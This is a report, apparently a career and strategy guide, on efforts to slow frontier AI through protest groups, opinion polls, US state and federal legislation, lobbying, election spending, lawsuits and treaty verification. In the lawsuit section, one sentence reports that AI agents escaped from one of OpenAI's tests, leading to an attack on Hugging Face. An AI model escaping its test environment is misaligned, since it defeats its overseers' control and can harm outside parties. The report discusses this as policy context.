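PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and is now a federation of national groups. PauseAI US shares the name but operates independently. PauseAI wants a global pause, overseen by an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Its members hold lawful marches, run conferences and meet politicians. At a London march in February 2026, organised with other groups, they also asked company heads to support a pause publicly, according to PauseAI (2026). PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) asks the German government to start treaty negotiations with other European countries. The German group has been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices, and 153 professors have signed its appeal.

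Stop AI, a group based around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested some members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of its organisers, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic that lasted about a month. Two other men fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that he would stop developing frontier models if every other major company did.

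Trazzi later started Stop the AI Race, which makes the same conditional demand of the heads of several companies. The demand suits an assurance game, because a leader who makes the promise gives up nothing until the rivals make it too. When an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined. There is no public evidence that the hunger strike influenced him, and rivals cannot check a spoken promise. The group has continued to hold small rallies. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes one held in September outside a software conference.

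Irreplaceable, which started in August 2026, took a different approach to recruitment by working with established organisations. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the group's founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions, who wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation. Its partners include the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, and Stop the AI Race. Established climate groups and unions already have members, local branches and lobbying experience, which a new AI group would need years to build.

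Protest crowds have been small given how many people worry about AI. Mills (2026) reports the largest recent attendance figure in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, but does not say where PauseAI's November rally took place.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London march by PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300 | PauseAI |
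| 17 September | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable's national walkout, 50 US cities and college campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
| 1 November | PauseAI rally, Berlin | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Mills |

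Miller describes two ways PauseAI UK could win. In one, it becomes a lobby with about 20 volunteers in every parliamentary constituency, who contact their MP whenever AI comes up. In the other, a serious AI accident frightens the public and a million people march on Westminster. Miller says attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Going from 1,000 people to a million takes about ten doublings, so at that rate the march would happen in 2032, about five years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers. The second plan therefore depends on the accident, and until it happens campaigners can only prepare, by training organisers and collecting the addresses of people who might march.

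The small crowds have also made the protests easier for opponents to dismiss. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) dismisses the September protests as staged. Two dozen people outside a conference do not prove that a mass movement exists. But the worry about AI is not manufactured, because national polls also find it among people who have never attended a protest.

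### How support changes with the question

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

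In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had asked a similar question but also let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. Only 19% chose "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 63% still said "too quickly". Offering a "not sure" option seems to reduce the other answers more than "too quickly". The two results also suggest that the dramatic events between February and September barely changed this opinion, although polls with different answer options can't confirm that.

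Small changes in wording can alter poll results considerably. In a May poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, 71% thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how the pace compared with people's expectations, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected. The Quinnipiac question measures surprise, and people can be surprised by fast progress and still welcome it.

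Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, fewer people supported stricter limits. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. Only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

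The institute, which campaigns for a ban, had people read descriptions before answering some of these survey questions. In one, they read that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level "potentially within months or even weeks", which may have changed the answers of people who had never heard this. Respondents could also support more than one approach, and some chose incompatible ones. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. A campaigner who tells a politician that two-thirds of voters want a pause is therefore overstating what those voters have committed to.

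These majorities have had so little effect because few voters consider AI the most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters in the November midterms named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, with the rest split among all other issues. In a voter poll earlier that year, 2% of respondents named AI as their single most important issue, according to Tradebytes (2026), a cryptocurrency site.

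The opinions of politicians' staff may matter even more, because they advise on which complaints are dangerous to ignore. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues they believed would be most important to Americans in deciding how to vote. They could pick three, and 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI or data centres.

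Local disputes over data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, offer one way round this. Residents can see a building site and know which official approves it. A poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found that 72% of people opposed having an AI data centre in their community, and Ortutay and Sanders note that the issue became prominent in major races. But stopping one data centre may only move it elsewhere, and stopping many would slow frontier AI only if it left companies with too few chips running. Voters also have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, so either party could still win over these voters but doesn't yet fear losing them.

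### Whether protest changes opinion or policy

Large protests tend to happen where opinion is already moving, so researchers find it hard to separate the effect of a protest from its cause. Some get round this by using rain, which keeps people at home on the day of a rally but has nothing to do with their politics. In 2013 the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places that were equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

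More people attended the Tea Party rallies in places where it didn't rain, and the local movement was stronger there afterwards. Republicans also gained more votes in those places in the 2010 elections, well over one for each additional protester, and local members of Congress then voted more conservatively. The rallies appear to have worked partly by recruiting people who went on to persuade others. This is encouraging for PauseAI, which uses protests to find volunteers. But PauseAI is non-partisan and much smaller than the Tea Party, which drew several hundred thousand people in one day and worked through a major party whose candidates could benefit directly.

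In a 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests lowered it. Using rainfall again, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, possibly enough to decide that year's election.

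Groups such as Stop AI hope that disruption will force people to pay attention, while moderate campaigners fear that it will discredit the whole movement. Experiments support part of each view. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme actions, such as blocking roads, reduced support for the movement that used them. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told about 2,800 people about a movement with a moderate group and a radical one. When the radical group used tactics such as property damage, people supported the moderate group more, because it looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

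A real blockade produced a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with the moderate environmental group Friends of the Earth. The researchers found no overall change in support for climate policies.

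Stop AI's blockades could therefore help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. That is hard when the main groups are called PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, and a newspaper reader may well blame all of them for what one does. Even a moderate group that becomes more popular still has to turn its popularity into policy, and the motorway study gives no reason to expect that it will.

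### The nuclear freeze campaign

Irreplaceable's organisers took their slogan from the largest American campaign to stop an arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was easy to explain, and neither side would have to stop alone. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York for disarmament. Nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that year approved it, and around 70% of people supported it in national polls.

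Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that afterwards "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." That summary omits the campaign's setbacks. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding and the Senate rejected the idea. That November the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. A year later President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently voted on other issues.

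The two countries never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the protests with pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Other historians give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. Both could be right, since pressure at home gave Reagan more reason to accept a deal once Gorbachev was willing to make one. Congress also restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons and purchases of the MX missile. These results were smaller, but they are easier to connect with pressure from voters.

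The freeze campaign had about as much support in polls as slowing AI has now, and roughly a thousand times the turnout of PauseAI's largest rally. It still failed to win its main demand, and the 1987 treaty came five years after its largest march. AI campaigners may not have five years if AI progresses as fast as they believe. One advantage they have over Forsberg is that the heads of the companies they want to restrain have called for a slower pace.

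### How campaigns go wrong

Campaigners lose credibility when they claim more than they can show, as in Irreplaceable's account of 1982. The same page quotes Amodei on the need to slow down beside a demand to freeze AI, although he has said that pacing does not mean halting. Technical demands can also damage credibility. PauseAI's website at one stage proposed requiring government approval to train any model with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a size that a lone programmer can train. Defenders answered that the page was probably out of date, but a politician's adviser who finds such a proposal may stop reading. Predictions with dates carry a similar risk, and some critics already treat the 2023 letter as a false alarm. Miller says that PauseAI UK deliberately uses a more measured tone than most advocacy groups.

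Coalitions bring in more people but make it harder to agree on what would count as success. One organiser of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. At the October walkout some signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a demand that a company could meet with better cooling while training models as fast as before. Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control of AI and protecting workers but differed on environmental harm, so a campaign that leads with the environment may also lose Republicans it could otherwise have won.

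PauseAI's leaders accept the risk. Maxime Fournes, who heads the international organisation, told the February march in London, "We do not agree on everything", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. He argued that people with such different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. Miller says that fear of losing a job can lead people to take extinction seriously, and that a group called PauseAI can't easily drop its main demand. The name gives PauseAI's own message some protection, but it doesn't bind coalition partners. A coalition can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance which offers it would refuse.

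Someone more skilful may also take over the pressure that campaigners create. Critics of mass campaigning cite the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railways, but on one influential account the railways came to use it against competitors. AI companies could support a "pause" run by an industry body that exempts their own research as safety work. The warning signs would be exemptions that only the largest companies can use, or inspectors whom those companies appoint. PauseAI organisers reply that a specific demand, a non-partisan position and members who know these tricks make such a takeover harder. They add that public anger about AI is growing anyway and would be easier to misuse if nobody organised it. That is a good reason to organise carefully, but these defences are largely untested because no government has yet offered PauseAI a deal.

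Violence does the most obvious damage to a campaign. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had helped found Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public chat forum but had no role in the organisation.

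Critics blame such attacks on campaigners who tell people AI companies may kill everyone. The organisations answer that they can be honest about a danger and still reject violence, and Miller calls PauseAI UK's commitment to nonviolence absolute. An open movement can't vet everyone who reads its messages, but it can set rules for its events, remove people who threaten others and report them quickly. Wasow's results suggest that preventing violence matters for strategy as well as ethics, since violence by a few can turn voters towards the other side.

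### Skills and daily work

Most of the work is ordinary community organising. Miller says the main tasks of PauseAI UK's local groups are giving a standard talk about AI risk to different audiences, meeting local politicians, and advertising protests and arranging transport to them. Paid staff train volunteers, write briefings for members of parliament, look for speakers and plan events. They often schedule a conference and a protest for the same weekend, because people are more willing to sign up for the conference and may then stay for the march.

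Volunteers do not need a technical degree, but they must be able to explain AI risk plainly and admit what they do not know. Organisers must also be patient, find useful work for newcomers, and have the judgement to turn down a dramatic claim or an unsuitable ally. Staff who meet politicians need a working knowledge of AI law. Press officers have to answer journalists quickly when an incident makes the news, because attention may last only a few days.

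First attempts can be discouraging. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting, at which an aide said that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The volunteer doubted this, because national surveys at the time showed widespread concern, but then realised that worried people rarely write to anyone. The volunteer's branch now gives newcomers sample emails, compares the replies and sends an experienced member to a first meeting if the volunteer wants one. It is still working out how to track which of its actions have any effect. One simple way would be to record what each politician said before the first contact and what they said, signed or voted for afterwards.

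Money is also tight. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. In June 2026, its funding from the international organisation was due to end within weeks, and its public appeal raised about £5,000 in the first few days.

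## Changing the law: lobbying, drafting bills, elections and government jobs

A politician who agrees that AI development should slow down still needs a bill to vote for. In the United States, a legislator introduces a bill, a committee amends it, both chambers pass it, and the president or a state governor signs it. An agency then writes detailed rules and enforces them, and companies can challenge those rules in court. Each stage gives opponents a chance to stop or weaken the measure. The effort can still be worthwhile because a law binds every company in its territory at once.

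### Where one person can matter

Few legislators employ anyone who knows how a training run works, so outsiders often write the first draft of a bill. For example, the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped write SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. A drafter's choice of verb can decide what a law does. If a duty begins when a company "deploys" a model, rather than when it "uses" one, its staff may be able to use the model in research for months before the duty applies.

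A lobbyist then needs a legislator to introduce the bill, preferably one with a seat on the committee that would consider it and a partner in the other party. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and so has great influence over which AI bills reach a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Aides to such members have more influence than their titles suggest, because they choose which proposals the member reads, write questions for hearings and negotiate amendments.

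Officials decide what a law means in practice. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to restrict or recall a model. Its AI Office needs staff who can judge these risk assessments. Those staff could delay a model's release in Europe, though the company could still train and use it elsewhere. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models but has no comparable power to recall them.

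The best-documented lobbying method is the briefing. In 2025 Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a London campaign group, described meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024. About a third were in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Few of them knew much about the risks of advanced AI. ControlAI explained the risks, then asked each politician to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful systems. About a third of them did, and by December 2025 ControlAI had more than 100 supporters.

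This is a high rate for such a small team, but politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Signing a statement is also less risky for politicians than voting against their party. A year later, Britain still had no law limiting frontier AI.

### What the states have passed

American states have gone further than Congress. The table lists the main bills in order.

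| Bill | Status | Main requirements | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | A safety plan and a means of shutdown before training; no use or release that carries an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; yearly audits | Could have delayed risky models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Very small |
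| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Very small |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Very small at first |
| California SB 27 | Introduced December 2026 | A waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve later ones | Real, but its exemption for smaller training runs could undo most of it |

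SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It defined catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it regulated models by size and cost when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended more transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, returned the next year with SB 53, which no longer prohibited anything because of its risk.

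New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a rule barring companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to drop that rule and to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were too unclear at the time for anyone to write precise rules. He says such early measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

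These laws can still hold a company to its own promises. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish what is in effect its frontier safety policy, setting out the safeguards it needs before training or releasing more capable models. If the company breaks that policy, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. So a company that had promised to stop at some threshold would break the law by continuing. But the company writes the policy and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine per violation is also only 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. There is no public evidence that SB 53 has delayed a model.

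The reports give outsiders information they can use to argue for stricter rules, but legislation takes time. Almost 23 months passed between when SB 1047 was introduced and when its weaker successor took effect, and the RAISE Act will have taken about 22. If the AI Futures Project's timeline is right, a campaign that starts from nothing today would probably finish too late. Campaigners can save time by pushing to amend an existing law or by keeping a finished draft ready for the next serious accident.

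### What Congress did in 2026

Congress had passed no law to slow frontier AI by early December. Its most visible attempts came in September, when two senators asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt with the AI Emergency Button Act, known as the "kill switch" bill. The attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected because he wanted lawmakers to understand AI regulation better first. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) defends the decision to block the bill.

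On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected the Senate to stay away until after the November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

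A single objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Senators often use the procedure to draw attention to a bill and make an opponent object in public. Warner's bill also might not have slowed development. A company could have given the board access while running its own final tests, and its researchers could have used the model in the meantime. The board might have found a reason to delay a dangerous model, but otherwise the bill would have delayed a release by at most 45 days and hardly slowed research.

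Other proposals would have gone further. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants to ban superintelligence. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, also proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) cites Warner's response to their proposal as an example of divisions among Democrats.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced models to government testing before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But senators told Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) that none of the bills was advancing.

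The most promising talks produced a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, in return for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

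Democrats won control of Congress in November, but any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. To become law, a bill also needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identifies Trump's opposition to regulation as a main reason agreement was hard to reach in September. His administration has preferred voluntary measures. A June order set up a review in which companies may show the government a model up to 30 days before launch. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August officials had finished the framework for this review but not published it.

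### The fight over overriding state laws

Companies that dislike state AI laws have asked Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a block then tried to add one to the annual defence bill, but failed in December. Republicans were divided both times. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, supporters and opponents were by then in a $150 million lobbying fight. Later that month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

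In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws on how companies develop AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), putting federal requirements for frontier developers in their place. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks it could displace all three existing state frontier laws. The bill would also give CAISI a basis in law, making the institute harder for a future administration to close.

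The think tank LawAI calls the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposes passing it as written. It wants a narrower override and stronger federal powers. For someone who wants slower development, losing future state laws such as SB 27 would matter more than losing the existing ones, which barely slow anything. Three years is also a long time if the most dangerous advances come in 2027 or 2028. The trade makes sense only if the federal law can itself delay a model and takes effect no later than the override.

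### The White House accord

On the same day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
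2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks organise risk control in a similar way, and the structure could catch mistakes that a single team would miss. But the accord sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and it creates no regulator or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary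 safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

The accord could still help someone drafting a bill. It acknowledges that its measures might eventually belong in law, and six companies have agreed in writing to outside audits, so they will find it harder to call such audits unworkable. But legislators have waited so far, and the accord also gives them an excuse to keep waiting.

### What the midterm money bought

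Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The two sides' super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. Each network supports candidates in both parties.

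| Race | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
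| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |

The New York and South Carolina figures come from Stan, and the others from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. The AI committees mostly avoided close contests in November. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes an Intercept analysis. The full analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,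 2026), describes committees changing tactics as voters of both parties turned against the industry.

These results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI law, because Republicans did badly across the country and most of those backed by either AI network lost. The New York primary is more informative because party did not matter there. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and opponents of regulation wanted to make an example of him. Public First outspent them by almost two to one and Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher may therefore vote on AI bills much as Bores would have, but legislators elsewhere have learned that writing such a bill can attract $8 million in spending against them.

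That threat may now be weaker. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters showed their opposition most clearly in local ballot measures, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 votes, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races.

Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election, and its donors have other ways to gain influence. In 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, who can veto any federal bill.

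### Do these rules favour large companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is mainly about cost. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes his argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Businesses that adapt many small models for their own use would have to pay these costs repeatedly. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million would spend 1%. Large companies could therefore welcome a rule that costs them money, because their smaller competitors would have to spend a larger share of revenue on it.

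Supporters of regulation answer that lawmakers can exempt small companies. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so almost no start-up has to follow them. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing also applies only above a compute threshold. These exemptions address much of the objection about start-ups, but a company just above the threshold still pays proportionally more to comply than Google does.

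Exemptions also leave gaps in safety. The column notes that smaller models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Regulating these models would strengthen Sacks's objection, but exempting them would let companies do some of the dangerous work below the threshold. A threshold based on measured capability would help with both problems, but evaluators already disagree about such measurements.

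Sacks's argument is most convincing for audits and paperwork. A waiting period or compute cap holds back the leaders while their rivals catch up if it covers only models more capable than any already in use. If it covers every company's new models equally, it tends to keep the leaders ahead. Campaigners who worry about regulatory capture therefore have a reason to prefer limits on the most capable models over general licensing.

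The companies' political spending also complicates the idea of a single industry plot. Anthropic has supported the network that wants stronger rules, while a founder of OpenAI has helped fund that network's opponent. Anthropic may still gain from the rules it supports, but a rule that benefits a company can also reduce danger. A better way to judge a rule is by who chooses the auditors and whether a new competitor could pass the same assessment. Amodei's plan would allow private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, and it calls for protections against political favouritism. Its success depends largely on whether companies could choose the most lenient evaluator, as bond issuers could choose the most lenient credit-rating agency before the 2008 financial crisis.

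### Asking a court to stop development

State attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection law, without waiting for the legislature to act, and a judge can issue a temporary order long before a trial. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has also asked a court to order a stop to development. Eight more states sued the company in October, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. California sued in November over the attack on Hugging Face.

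To win an order before trial, a state usually has to show that it is likely to win the case, that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair later, and that the order would serve the public. Judges also try to fit the order to the harm. If a chatbot has given children dangerous advice, the natural remedy is to change or withdraw that chatbot, and a judge may see little reason to stop the company from training its successor. California's case concerns development more directly because the agents escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. Even a complete victory would bind only the company being sued, so its rivals could continue.

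Lawsuits can slow development indirectly. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to test for longer, and lawyers can demand internal documents that later help legislators. Lawsuits can also backfire, since a company that fears one may write less down. No court had ordered a halt to frontier training by early December 2026.

### Skills and warning signs

People who draft bills need legal training or a close partnership with someone who has it. Lobbyists need to explain a technical point in five minutes, know when a committee will meet, and keep working with legislators who have voted against them. They should also know the legal limits on their employer's political work. An American charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates, which is why many groups have a separate organization for political work.

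Government jobs suit people who can carry out decisions they dislike. Technical staff are scarce, so an engineer who can read an evaluation report may gain influence quickly. Many posts require citizenship, some require a security clearance, and conflict-of-interest rules may force a former AI company employee to sell shares. Officials can't campaign the way advocates can, and a new administration may end their programme.

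Everyone doing this work needs to be able to tell when a bill has lost its force, because its title and its sponsor's speeches may stay the same. Legislators made the most important change to the RAISE Act when they replaced a ban on risky releases with a duty to publish. A maximum fine of $1 million is another warning sign, since a company could treat it as a minor expense. So is a late start, such as 2028 for the Illinois audits, or a duty that begins only at public release. The effect of exemptions such as SB 27's is also worth calculating.

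A federal bill also needs to be checked for whether it overrides state laws before its own duties take effect. Enforcement can also fail if the agency has no money for technical staff or if companies choose their own assessors. One way to test any draft is to apply it to the most recent frontier model and work out what the developer would have had to stop doing, and for how many days. SB 53 would not have required the developer to stop doing anything unless it had already promised to.

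## Research on how to check that a limit is kept

A government can inspect companies on its own territory and fine those that break a limit, but it can't do this to companies in a rival country. Before it restricts its own companies, it needs verification, a way to check that the other side is keeping its promise.

The assurance game described earlier shows how much difference early detection can make. If its scores are treated as amounts, country A gets 3 when both sides slow down, 1 when it slows down while country B secretly races, and 2 when it races. If A thinks B will comply with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average. That is more than 2 only if p is above 50%. If inspectors would catch B soon enough for A to start again and end up with 1.8 instead of 1, slowing down is worth 1.8 + 1.2p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above about 17%. Early detection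 can therefore make it worthwhile for A to sign an agreement with a rival that it thinks will probably cheat.

Problems of detection have shaped treaties before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to detect them. Seismologists worked on the problem for decades, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests relies on a worldwide network of seismometers.

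AI verification researchers hope to finish their work before negotiators need it. They propose a method, engineers build it and try to defeat it, and government specialists learn how far they can trust it. If leaders then want an agreement, negotiators can write the method into the text instead of waiting years for one. Better verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will take effect, however. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force because some governments have not ratified it, even though the instruments for detecting tests have improved.

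### A draft agreement between the United States and China

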